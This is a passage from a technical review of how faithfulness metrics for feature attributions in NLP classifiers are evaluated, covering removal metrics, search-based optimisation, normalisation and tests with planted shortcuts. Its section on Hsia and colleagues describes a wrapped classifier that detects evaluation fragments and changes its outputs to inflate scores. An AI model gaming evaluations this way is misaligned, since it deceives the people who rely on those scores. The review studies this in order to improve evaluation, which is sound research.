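With a beam size of 1, the search keeps only "film" after the first step, because removing it causes the largest drop, and the drops add up to 0.37 after the second step. With a beam size of 2, it also keeps "superb", and removing "great" as well at the next step lowers the probability to 0.41. Removing the last word adds 0.44 in any order. Comprehensiveness is the average of the four terms, the first of which is always zero. It is 0.20 for the first search and 0.25 for the second, which is the true maximum.

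The result is a ranking, with scores from 1 to L. Zhou and Shah shift all the scores by the same amount, chosen so that as many as possible have the same sign as under word omission. This keeps the ranking but lets some words count against the prediction. Zhou and Shah list as a limitation that the scores still don't show whether one word matters slightly more or far more than the next.

### How far the search got ahead

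Zhou and Shah explained the predictions of a RoBERTa sentiment classifier on SST, using a beam size of 100.

| Attribution | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Word omission | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
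| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Beam search scored best on each metric and on the difference between them. Even with a beam size of 1 it scored 0.697, ahead of LIME, and most of the further gain came by a beam size of 10. This suggests that 0.720 is close to the maximum but does not prove it, because beam search can miss good orders that start badly.

Part of this result is unsurprising, since a method that optimises a score should get a high one. It matters more whether the resulting attributions are also good in ways the search did not optimise for, and Zhou and Shah ran several checks of this.

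### Checks for overfitting

A search could exploit the exact formula of its target metric while missing the general idea that changing important words should change the prediction. Zhou and Shah therefore scored the same attributions with four metrics the search had not used. Insertion rank correlation is the version of monotonicity that uses only the order of the words.

| Attribution | Single-token flip (higher is better) | Flip fraction (lower is better) | Deletion rank correlation (higher is better) | Insertion rank correlation (higher is better) |
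|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word omission | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 | 0.396 |
| LIME | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 | 0.342 |
| Beam search | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 | 0.423 |
| SHAP | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 | 0.458 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.9% | 39.6% | 0.369 | 0.468 |
| Gradient saliency | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.162 | 0.521 |
| Random | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 | 0.599 |

Beam search ranks first on flip fraction and third on single-token flip and deletion rank correlation, behind word omission and LIME. Word omission is optimal for single-token flip here, so its score of 26.4% is the highest any attribution could get, and beam search comes close. Flip fraction is a weaker check than it looks, because it removes words in the same cumulative order as comprehensiveness and only summarises the result differently.

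Random scores beat every method on insertion rank correlation. Zhou and Shah trace this to words that count against the prediction, such as "boring" in a review that is positive overall. The metric adds words from least to most important, so these words, which have negative scores, go in first. With a good attribution, the probability therefore falls before it rises. With random scores, it moves more or less steadily from its value for an empty text to its value for the full text, which gives a better correlation.

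Arya and colleagues dropped all words with negative scores before checking for a steady rise, but Zhou and Shah show that this version is easy to cheat. An attribution method can subtract a constant from its scores until only the top word scores above zero. It then gets a perfect correlation whenever removing that word lowers the probability.

They also say that users of the metric, including Chan and colleagues, often overlooked the flaw. But Chan and colleagues found that monotonicity ranked real methods above random scores in 76% of pairs with BERT on SST. Their version uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order, and they tested a different classifier, so the flaw may not affect both versions equally.

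### Checks for exploiting the classifier

The search may also pick up accidents in the classifier's behaviour. Deleting a word might change the prediction drastically in one fragment of a sentence and hardly at all in others. Beam search could rank the word near the top because of that one fragment, whereas LIME and SHAP average over many fragments.

If beam search's rankings relied on such accidents, small changes to the order should ruin their scores. Zhou and Shah added random noise with standard deviation s to every word's rank and recomputed the metrics. As s increased, beam search's scores on comprehensiveness and flip fraction fell slightly faster than those of the other methods, but they were still the best on both metrics at s = 4, when many words had changed places.

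This is good evidence against rankings that work only in one exact order. But the noise test would not detect a word whose absence makes the classifier react oddly in nearly every fragment, as a missing comma might, because that word would still seem important after a few swaps.

Zhou and Shah also compared each attribution with human annotators' sentiment scores for individual words in SST. The attributions from beam search matched these scores better than those from any other method except LIME. Zhou and Shah acknowledge that this check assumes an accurate sentiment classifier relies mainly on sentiment words. The check is also close to a test of plausibility.

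In their last check, they replaced the labels of the texts with random ones and then inserted or swapped words to reveal the new label, so that a classifier could do well only by using those words. They measured precision, the share of these words that an attribution ranks at the top. Averaged over the six variants of the test, beam search and LIME both had a precision of 0.79. Beam search did better when only one class had received an extra sentence (0.92 against 0.84), a set-up that resembles the removal metrics. LIME did better when both classes had received one (0.72 against 0.67).

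Beam search therefore did not find more of the words that the classifier was using, although it clearly beat LIME on the target metric. Zhou and Shah fairly describe its performance as comparable or favourable to that of other methods, but this result is not evidence that the last 0.07 on the target metric reflects greater faithfulness.

Hase and colleagues had earlier found clearer signs of exploitation by searching for the best selection of words at each cut-off. Each method typically got 1,000 passes through the model per text. Their best method, Parallel Local Search, runs ten searches from random starting selections, each moving to a neighbouring selection whenever that one scores better. They also tried a much cruder search that draws selections at random and keeps the best one, and even this beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

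On SNLI, its selections had a sufficiency of −1.5 points on ordinary models, so the classifier was on average more confident when given the chosen fragments than the full texts. On models that Hase and colleagues had prepared for missing words, the figure was 15.4. They conclude that the metrics are easier to optimise when fragments are unfamiliar, because it is then easier to find one that makes the classifier's confidence extreme. Sufficiency changed little on the other datasets, but the best comprehensiveness the crude search found fell on all five. As with their other comparisons, the prepared models may also have come to rely on more words.

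In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) directly optimised the insertion score of attributions for image classifiers. This score is related to sufficiency and tracks the classifier's output as pixels are added in order of importance. Their method got the highest insertion scores of all those they tested. They then switched off the internal features that had supported the prediction on the original image. The optimised attributions kept about 80% of their insertion score, so the selected pixels had mostly produced the right output through other features. With no constraint on the search, the method could make the classifier predict the target class from an all-black image.

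Zhang and McMillan could gradually fade each of an image's thousands of pixels, so their search had much more freedom than one that orders 19 words, and their result may not carry over to text. However, Zhou and Shah looked only at the classifier's outputs, and no check of that kind can detect this failure.

### The dilemma

If comprehensiveness minus sufficiency defines a good attribution, then the attribution with the highest value is the best one, and there is no reason to compute LIME's, which scores lower and takes about as long as the search. Rejecting the search result because it could have exploited the formula or the classifier means accepting that an unfaithful attribution can get a high score, which casts doubt on high scores for LIME as well.

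Zhou and Shah accept the first option and recommend using the search. Hase and colleagues accept it only if the classifier has learned to handle missing words. They consider the optimum trustworthy for such a classifier and recommend Parallel Local Search for finding it.

Defenders of the metrics can reply that a score may be useful evidence without defining quality. This is the usual reading of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. On this view, comprehensiveness can reasonably rank LIME above gradient saliency, because neither method was designed to maximise it, even if it is useless as a target. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on a clear line between methods that optimise the metric and methods that do not. LIME and word omission fall somewhere in between, because they remove words and measure how the output changes, as the metric does.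 Defenders would also need separate evidence that the metric is accurate for ordinary methods, and tests against random attributions provide only a little.

Zhou and Shah explain why the problem does not arise when researchers evaluate predictions. Accuracy compares predictions with correct labels that the classifier cannot see, whereas comprehensiveness uses only the text, the attribution and the classifier, all of which an attribution method can access. A test with planted answers again hides some information, so Zhou and Shah call it unsolvable, but it covers only the kinds of answers that researchers know how to plant.

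They call the two-way link between metrics and methods the "definition-evaluation duality". They argue that researchers should study ideas such as gradients and sufficiency in their own right, instead of treating some, like gradients, as definitions and others, like sufficiency, as tests. They propose evaluating an explanation by whether it makes a measurable difference to a practical task, such as finding a classifier's errors. However, an explanation can help users without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation shows.

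Shanklin and colleagues applied the duality to a method for explaining credit decisions. US lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing them with a form of Shapley value. Shanklin and colleagues worked out which metric this choice maximises. The metric takes groups of factors in the application and correlates the share of the stated reasons in each group with the change in the applicant's score when that group's factors take the values of an approved applicant. Writing the method as a metric made its assumptions visible, such as the choice of the approved applicant, and allowed them to ask which of these the law supports. They found support for some and left others open. In their view, both the metric and its optimum have to be justified by how the explanation will be used.

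### Changing the classifier instead of the attribution

A developer can also raise faithfulness scores by altering the classifier. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Jennifer Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to recognise whether an input was an original text, the 10% of words that an attribution had selected, or the text without those words. The classifier wrapped with this detector behaves as before on original texts, but it gives the predicted class a probability of 1 on the selected words alone and 0 on the remaining words.

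On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.18 to 0.89. The classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4, and its attributions for normal texts did not change. Random attributions with the wrapper scored 0.65, higher than LIME without it (0.38).

The wrapper is a deliberate trick that matters only if a user is deceived about the classifier. But it shows that a comprehensiveness score partly measures how the classifier responds to fragments, which also varies between classifiers without a wrapper. Edin and colleagues show that this variation makes comparisons between classifiers unreliable. They found eleven studies in leading venues that make such comparisons, often to argue that a new way of training makes a model's explanations more faithful.

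### Perfect attributions with different scores

Edin and colleagues begin with two linear models, each with four inputs that are either 0 or 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

When all four inputs are 1, both models output 1.0. In a linear model, each input's contribution is its weight, so the weights are perfectly faithful attributions. To compute comprehensiveness, Edin and colleagues set the inputs to 0 one at a time, in descending order of importance, and average the drops in output. For f₁, the drops are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. For f₂, they are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90.

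Sufficiency removes the inputs in ascending order of importance, which leaves the most important ones at each step. The drops are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 for f₁, and 0.0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 for f₂. The averages are 0.50 and 0.35, and lower is better. Both attributions are exactly right, but f₂ scores better on both metrics because it relies mostly on one input.

Carton and colleagues' rescaling would not remove this difference. It divides by the drop for an empty input, which is 1.0 for both models.

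Two other toy models show the effect of interactions. In the first, an input matters only if its partner is missing (∨ means "or"). In the second, both partners must be present (∧ means "and"):

f₃ = 0.7(x₁ ∨ x₂) + 0.3(x₃ ∨ x₄)

f₄ = 0.7(x₁ ∧ x₂) + 0.3(x₃ ∧ x₄)

Edin and colleagues tried every order of removal to find the best possible scores. The table also shows the scores for Shapley values. In both models, the Shapley values are 0.35 for x₁ and x₂ and 0.15 for x₃ and x₄.

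| Model | Best comprehensiveness | Best sufficiency | Comprehensiveness of Shapley values | Sufficiency of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₃ (OR) | 0.60 | 0.325 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| f₄ (AND) | 0.925 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

For the OR model, comprehensiveness is highest when x₁ and x₂ are ranked first, since removing only one of them has no effect. Sufficiency is best when the top two inputs come from different pairs, because one from each pair is enough to keep the output at 1.0, so no ranking can get the best score on both metrics. The conflict is reversed for the AND model, where comprehensiveness is highest when the top two inputs come from different pairs and sufficiency is best when they are x₁ and x₂.

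Zhou and Shah's results on SST suggest that one attribution can be nearly optimal on both metrics, but these toy models show that this is not always possible. They also limit the claim of *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which trains a neural network to produce attributions that optimise many faithfulness metrics at once. Its theorem states that an attribution that is optimal for a family of correlation metrics is also optimal for six ranking metrics, two of which correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The proof assumes that such an attribution exists, but none can exist for the OR and AND models, because no ranking is the best on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

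### Normalised AOPC

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, as Edin and colleagues define them, are the same calculation with the order of removal reversed. The highest possible average drop is therefore the best comprehensiveness and the worst sufficiency, and the lowest is the reverse. Edin and colleagues rescale every score by these two limits, which they find separately for each classifier and text:

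Normalised AOPC = (score − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

This calculation follows the paper's pseudocode. The paper's printed equation instead subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would give scores between −1 and 0. With the pseudocode version, the best comprehensiveness is 1 and the best sufficiency is 0. Both linear models get these scores when the attributions are their true weights, so their scores no longer differ.

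For short texts, Edin and colleagues found the limits by trying every order. For longer ones, they adapted Zhou and Shah's beam search, running it once for each limit and doubling the beam size until the limits stopped changing. A beam size of 5 was enough on most datasets, but AG News needed 1,000. They suspect that some AG News predictions change only when several words are removed together, as in the "great superb film" example, but they did not test this.

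The limits varied widely among real classifiers. On Yelp reviews of up to 12 words, the upper limit on comprehensiveness averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 is close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second.

Edin and colleagues then scored eight attribution methods on twelve public language models, with and without normalisation. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the two sets of rankings. A value of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means that as many pairs swap places as keep their order.

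| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation changes the ranking of models considerably. The value of 0.25 for comprehensiveness on AG News means that only about 63% of pairs of models keep their order. Edin and colleagues say that agreement is lower for models than for methods on every dataset, but sufficiency on SNLI is an exception. Only three of the twelve models were trained for SNLI and three for AG News, so those figures rest on few comparisons.

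Normalisation mostly preserves the ranking of methods within one model. On a single text the ranking cannot change, because every method's score goes through the same formula with the same two limits. Diagnosticity compares two attributions of one prediction, so normalisation would not change the diagnosticity of comprehensiveness. The ranking can change only when scores are averaged over many texts, because the formula gives more weight to texts whose two limits are close together.

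Suppose one text has limits of 0.10 and 0.20 and another has 0.10 and 0.90. Method P scores 0.20 and 0.50 on them, and method Q scores 0.12 and 0.62. Q has the higher raw average, 0.37 against 0.35. After normalisation, P scores 1.0 and 0.5 and Q scores 0.2 and 0.65, so P has the higher average, 0.75 against 0.425. Reversals like this probably explain why the coefficients for methods are not all 1. Edin and colleagues recommend normalising unless a study only ranks methods within one model.

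Results from Hase and colleagues, one of the eleven studies, show why the limits matter. On the question-answering dataset BoolQ, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 on ordinary models to 36.3 on the prepared ones. The best score that Parallel Local Search found fell too, from 72.8 to 47.8, so LIME's share of the best known score rose from 71% to 76%. Its share rose on four of the five datasets and fell on SNLI. On BoolQ, LIME's scores alone would have suggested a loss of faithfulness. This comparison is rough because it ignores the lower limits and lets the search choose a separate set of words for each cut-off.

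*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also includes the new metric in its evaluation of text generation, which covers six language models. However, it describes the metric as an average drop over the deletion steps, which is AOPC before normalisation.

### What normalisation does not change

Normalisation does not remove all differences between classifiers. On long Yelp reviews, DecompX, a method designed for networks such as BERT, scored 0.75 in normalised comprehensiveness for a BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa may combine words in ways that current methods do not assume. They say that confirming this would require studying the models' internal mechanisms.

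Such a gap does not necessarily mean that one attribution is less accurate. In the toy models, Shapley values get a normalised comprehensiveness of 1.0 for the OR model and about 0.73 for the AND model. The Shapley values are correct in both cases, but they measure something slightly different from comprehensiveness.

The upper limit is the score of an attribution optimized for the metric, so the same dilemma applies. If a classifier reacts erratically to masked texts, the search may find an order of masking words that produces an unusually large drop for no good reason. That makes the limit too high, so every real method looks less faithful on that classifier. Anyone who distrusts Zhou and Shah's attributions has the same reason to distrust a scale on which they score 1.

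Normalisation also leaves open how to remove words. Edin and colleagues replaced words with the mask symbol, but GPT-2 has no such symbol, so they used its end-of-text marker instead. On SNLI, GPT-2's sufficiency and comprehensiveness were similar, as if it hardly mattered whether the important or the unimportant words were replaced first. Edin and colleagues suspect that end-of-text markers in mid-sentence quickly make the input unlike anything in GPT-2's training data, so its output changes whichever words they replace. Normalisation does not correct this, because the limits it divides by come from the same altered inputs.

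Normalisation also doesn't resolve the circularity objection. If word omission scores well because it masks words just as the metric does, it keeps that advantage on every text, since normalisation never changes the order of two methods on the same text.

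## Tests on classifiers whose reasons are known

Researchers can avoid the circularity of removal metrics by planting a cue in the training data that decides the label. If they show that the classifier follows the cue, a faithful attribution should rank the cue's tokens first. This test requires no word removal and no random attribution as a baseline.

### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues describe such a procedure for text in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. A shortcut is a rule that a classifier learns from its training data but that is unlikely to hold elsewhere. For example, BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignore the text of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The procedure has six steps:

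1. Choose a type of shortcut and the tokens that will express it.
2. Add synthetic examples to a real dataset. Each is a randomly chosen text with the shortcut tokens inserted and the label set by the shortcut, whatever the text says. Also build a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
3. Train one classifier on the original data and another of the same design on the mixed data.
4. Check that the second classifier follows the shortcut.
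5. Compute attributions for the second classifier with each method.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the shortcut tokens.

Bastings and colleagues used special tokens such as "#0" and "#1", which never occur in the original data, so no ordinary text could contradict the rule. They tested three shortcuts:

- **Single token:** "#0" gives the text label 0 and "#1" gives it label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" decide the label only if another special token is also in the text.
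- **Ordered pair:** the text contains both "#0" and "#1", and whichever comes first decides the label.

For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted just one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone did not predict the label. The datasets were SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic. The classifiers were BERT and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

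The classifiers trained on mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of the synthetic test texts correctly, while those trained on the original data got 50%, no better than guessing. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.6 points or less on average. These checks show that the shortcut decides the label, but not that the classifier needs both tokens of a two-token shortcut. A classifier that used only the first "#0" or "#1" in a text would also label every ordered pair correctly. The lone tokens in the training data make the classifier less likely to learn that rule, but neither check includes texts with lone tokens. If a classifier did learn it, a faithful attribution might rank only one of the two tokens at the top and receive half the score.

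### Which methods ranked the shortcut first

Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut. They checked only the top token for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others. The table averages their results over the three datasets. Integrated gradients uses the reference input that worked best overall for each classifier, which was zero embeddings for the LSTM and the mask symbol for BERT. LIME uses 3,000 altered texts.

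| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, vector length | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Gradient, average | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
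| LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The best method depends on the classifier. The length of the gradient vector is nearly perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it typically picks out only one of the two tokens. Gradient × input works much better for the LSTM than for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients may be less noisy because its residual connections carry each layer's input forward alongside its output, but they did not test this.

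Success on a simple shortcut does not reliably predict success on a harder one. Gradient × input ranked the single token first in every LSTM test, but on IMDB its precision fell to 0.35 for the token in context. Results also depend on a method's settings. With BERT and the single token, integrated gradients scored 0.71 on SST-2 and 0.99 on IMDB with the mask symbol as the reference input, and 0.79 and 0.28 with the padding symbol. Each figure comes from one training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

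The averaged gradient matters for the tests against random attributions because Chan and colleagues used it as one of the six method variants they presumed faithful. Its precision of about 0.4 with BERT is far above the 0.05 or so expected from random scores on a 20-token text with a single cue. But on the toxicity data, it ranked the single cue first in 41% of texts and still gave it an average rank of 48, which implies an average rank of about 81 in the remaining texts. This would be expected if the average were large for the cue but had an arbitrary sign, placing the cue sometimes at the top and sometimes near the bottom. A random attribution would often do better than one that places the cue near the bottom, so ε may be high for this variant.

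### Labels that only the cue can predict

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, get a stronger guarantee that a classifier uses a planted cue by making the other evidence unreliable. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add a cue that matches the resulting label. A classifier that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. With r = 0.5, the original words don't help predict the label, so a classifier with high accuracy must be using the cue.

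In a set of text experiments, researchers assigned random labels to 12,000 beer reviews, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A recurrent network with attention reached over 97% accuracy. The articles were the only informative words, but they received an average of 10.3% of the attention over 11 training runs, while making up 7.9% of the words.

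A second experiment split each review in half. The articles in one half matched the label, while those in the other half were randomly set to all "a" or all "the". When the informative articles were in the first half, they received 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points between runs. When they were in the second half, they received 12.0%, and the uninformative articles received about 12.6%. The attention weights were therefore a poor guide to which words mattered.

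Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, in which one network selects some of the words and a second classifies the text from those words alone. In the first experiment, the selections were close to ideal in all but one setting. In the second, a version trained by reinforcement learning missed some informative articles and selected uninformative ones. Unselected words cannot affect a rationale model's classification, but some selected words may have no effect either.

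They also warn that a classifier can use the absence of a cue. If only positive texts contained a special word, the classifier could predict "negative" because the word was missing, and no token in a negative text would be the right one to highlight. Planting a different cue in each class, as both text studies do, reduces this problem.

### Mosaics of ordinary sentences

In *TextFocus*, Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024) join ordinary sentences from different classes into a "mosaic", without changing the training data, and compute an attribution for one target class. Positive scores should fall in the sentences of that class and negative scores in the others. The mosaics contain only sentences that the classifier labels correctly. Each has four sentences for SST-2 and for a set of tweets labelled with six emotions, and two texts for IMDB. Half of the texts in each mosaic belong to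 the target class.

TextFocus = (positive scores in target sentences + size of negative scores elsewhere) / (size of all scores)

Each sentence's total is first divided by its length. The paper's printed formula leaves negative scores negative, which would distort the ratio, so it should presumably use their absolute values.

For example, suppose the mosaic is "a superb film / a dull plot", the target class is "positive", and an attribution gives "superb" 0.6, "film" −0.1, "dull" −0.5 and "plot" 0.1. The scores for "superb" and "dull" are correctly placed and add up to 1.1 in absolute value, out of a total of 1.3. The sentences have equal lengths, so TextFocus is 0.85.

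With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, integrated gradients averaged 0.918 on SST-2, 0.830 on IMDB and 0.943 on the tweets. LIME averaged 0.902, 0.852 and 0.845. The averaged gradient, gradient × input, DeepLift and a gradient-based form of SHAP all scored close to 0.5, as random scores would. When Mariotti and colleagues replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones as a check, the average for integrated gradients on SST-2 fell from 0.91 to 0.51.

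The low score for gradients is consistent with their success at finding shortcuts in BERT, which came from using the length of the gradient vector. Length has no sign, and TextFocus needs signed scores, so Mariotti and colleagues used the average of the vector's components instead. That average was also poor at finding shortcuts.

We know much less about the classifier's reasons with a mosaic than with a planted cue, because we know which sentences should contain the evidence but not which words. An attribution that gave every word, even "a" and "the", 1 in the positive sentences and −1 in the negative ones would score perfectly. An attribution based on a list of emotional words, without using the classifier, would also score well. The random-weights check shows that the scores of integrated gradients depend on the classifier, but not that a high TextFocus score requires this. Mariotti and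 colleagues add that a sentence labelled positive may contain criticism, in which case a correct attribution would score lower.

### From planted cues to ordinary predictions

A classifier may combine a planted cue with other evidence, and there is then no agreed value for the cue's share of the credit. Zhou and colleagues calculate a lower bound from Shapley values. They treat the planted features M and the original features O as two players, with the classifier's accuracy, a, as the payoff:

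Share of M = ½ × [ a(M) − a(nothing) + a(M and O) − a(O) ] / [ a(M and O) − a(nothing) ]

A perfect two-class classifier has an accuracy of 0.5 with no features and 1 with the planted features, whether or not it also has the original ones. If the original features alone can give an accuracy of at most r, where r is at least 0.5, the planted features should get at least 1.5 − r of the credit. With random labels, r is 0.5 and they should get all of it. With the original labels intact, r is 1 and the guaranteed share falls to half. The synthetic test texts of Bastings and colleagues are close to the random-label case, because their labels have no connection with the original words.

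A planted cue is a single word or pair that overrides everything else and always supports the predicted class. In ordinary sentiment classification, many words each contribute a little, some of them against the prediction. Tests with planted cues therefore favour unsigned methods, such as the length of the gradient vector. Bastings and colleagues recommend this method for BERT when the question is whether a simple combination of tokens could determine the label. Their results give little reason to extend the recommendation to ordinary predictions, since a method's success often did not carry over from one-token cues to two-token cues, or from an LSTM to BERT.

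### Do removal metrics agree with planted answers?

Researchers could test faithfulness metrics directly by planting a cue, ranking attribution methods by their precision in finding it, ranking them again by comprehensiveness or sufficiency on the same classifier, and comparing the two rankings. No study of text classifiers appears to have published this comparison. Zhou and colleagues recommended in 2021 that researchers first calibrate new metrics against a known truth, and Chan and colleagues left a similar test with linear regression to future work.

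Existing results allow only an indirect comparison of the two kinds of test. In Zhou and Shah's comprehensiveness scores on SST, LIME beat integrated gradients, which beat gradient saliency. When a cue was planted in SST-2 and the classifier was BERT, LIME again beat integrated gradients, but the length of the gradient vector beat both. The two studies used different classifiers and may have reduced the gradient to one number in different ways. A planted cue also removes the disadvantage that the gradient's length has no sign. The gradient's move from last to first among these methods is a reason to run the direct test, but it does not show which kind of test is wrong.

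Zhou and Shah's search for the best removal score did no better than LIME on planted words. This does not settle the matter either, because they measured the removal scores and the precision on different classifiers.

The two kinds of test can also disagree because they measure different things. In the beer reviews, every article carries the same information. Suppose one attribution ranks all the articles first, while another ranks one article first and then words that do not matter. If the classifier can decide from a single article, both attributions get an excellent sufficiency score, although the second misses most of the cue.

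### Adding known amounts of noise

Researchers can also create attributions of known relative quality without knowing the classifier's reasons. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) adds random noise to an established attribution at six levels, from 0 to 1.0. If noise makes an attribution worse, a reliable metric should rank the six versions from least to most noisy.

The removal metric called Fidelity has two forms. The first measures how much accuracy falls after removing the top-ranked tokens, much like comprehensiveness, and the second measures how much it falls after keeping only those tokens, much like sufficiency. One test averaged the metric over selections of 5% to 95% of the input and calculated the rank correlation between its score and the noise level. The ideal correlation is −1 for the first form and 1 for the second.

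On the CIFAR-100 image dataset, the first form's correlation with the noise level was 0.81 with one attribution method, where −1.00 is ideal, so noisier attributions generally scored better. The text results, which used integrated gradients, were far better. With an LSTM on SST-2, both forms ordered the six versions perfectly. With a small transformer, the first form reached −0.94, the value that swapping two neighbouring levels would produce. On BoolQ, the paper reports 1.00 for the first form. This must be a sign error, because the second form has a correlation of 1.00 with the noise level and −1.00 with the first form.

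Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference between images and text to how robust the classifiers are to missing input. Masking 10% of the input lowered accuracy by 31.4 points for the image classifier, but by only 2.6 for the LSTM and 7.6 for the transformer on SST-2. Their metric, F-Fidelity, fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on randomly masked inputs. It then removes a random half of the selected tokens, up to 10% of the text, and averages over 50 draws. F-Fidelity ordered the versions perfectly for the transformer on SST-2, but Zheng and colleagues recommend simpler removal metrics when classifiers cope well with missing input, as they do in many text tasks.

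This is the best direct evidence that removal metrics respond to the quality of a token attribution. It does not show that they can separate two good methods, because the noise increased in steps of 20% and real methods may differ by less. The results are averages over a dataset, so they do not show how often the metric is right about an individual text. Every version came from the same method, so the test could not reveal a bias that favours LIME or word omission over integrated gradients.

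### Explanations from edited models

The Rihanna example, which uses two edited copies of a language model, comes from Causal Diagnosticity, a test Zaman and Srivastava published in 2025. The test evaluates metrics for written explanations, not for token attributions.

The first of the four tasks, fact-checking, uses yes-or-no questions. In the analogy task, a model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to". Both copies of the model represent Paris as a French city, but only one represents it as the capital of France. In object counting, a model counts the fruits among "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit". The answer is still two after a copy is edited to treat the countertop as a fruit and the grape as furniture. The last task requires several steps of reasoning, such as working out whether one actor has more children than another.

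In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the models by putting the new facts in the prompt, and used explanations constructed to match. They tested six metrics on Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer. Four metrics corrupt the reasoning that precedes the answer by cutting it short, adding mistakes, paraphrasing it or replacing it with dots. CC-SHAP compares each input token's contribution to the answer with its contribution to the explanation, and also works on explanations written after the answer. The table gives the diagnosticity scores, where 0.5 is chance.

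| Metric | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma | Several steps, Qwen | Several steps, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with dots | 0.828 | 0.893 | 0.630 | 0.843 | 0.682 | 0.585 |
| Cut short | 0.756 | 0.838 | 0.566 | 0.724 | 0.468 | 0.435 |
| Add mistakes | 0.534 | 0.427 | 0.614 | 0.579 | 0.542 | 0.402 |
| Paraphrase | 0.556 | 0.525 | 0.425 | 0.385 | 0.448 | 0.525 |
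| CC-SHAP, before answer | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.488 |
| CC-SHAP, after answer | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.551 | 0.466 | 0.438 | 0.658 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.512 |

Replacing the reasoning with dots gave the highest score in five of the six columns. The table omits the analogy task because Zaman and Srivastava consider those results unreliable. They checked each edit by testing whether the edited model gave the faithful explanation a higher probability than the unfaithful one. The edited models nearly always did so for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies, probably because the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities.

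The results also depend on how the metrics are scored. In an earlier version of the paper, Zaman and Srivastava counted ties as failures and concluded that the metrics often failed to beat a random baseline. Simulatability, which produces mostly ties, scored 0.013 on fact-checking with Qwen, against 0.501 in the published version. But the score for replacing the reasoning with dots rose from 0.280 to 0.893 on fact-checking with Gemma. Half credit for ties could have raised it only to 0.64, so something else must have changed too. The published version notes that using the signed change in the answer's score instead of its absolute size makes a large difference, which may be part of the reason.

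The design could be adapted to token attributions. Researchers would train two classifiers to follow different planted cues, then insert both cues into the same text so that the classifiers give it the same label. The attribution for the first classifier would be faithful to that classifier and unfaithful to the second. The unfaithful attribution would be a real one, computed for a similar prediction, rather than random numbers. A metric that ignored the classifier and only counted emotional words would score the same attribution higher whichever classifier was being explained, so it would be right half the time.

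## Benchmarks that score many methods under many metrics

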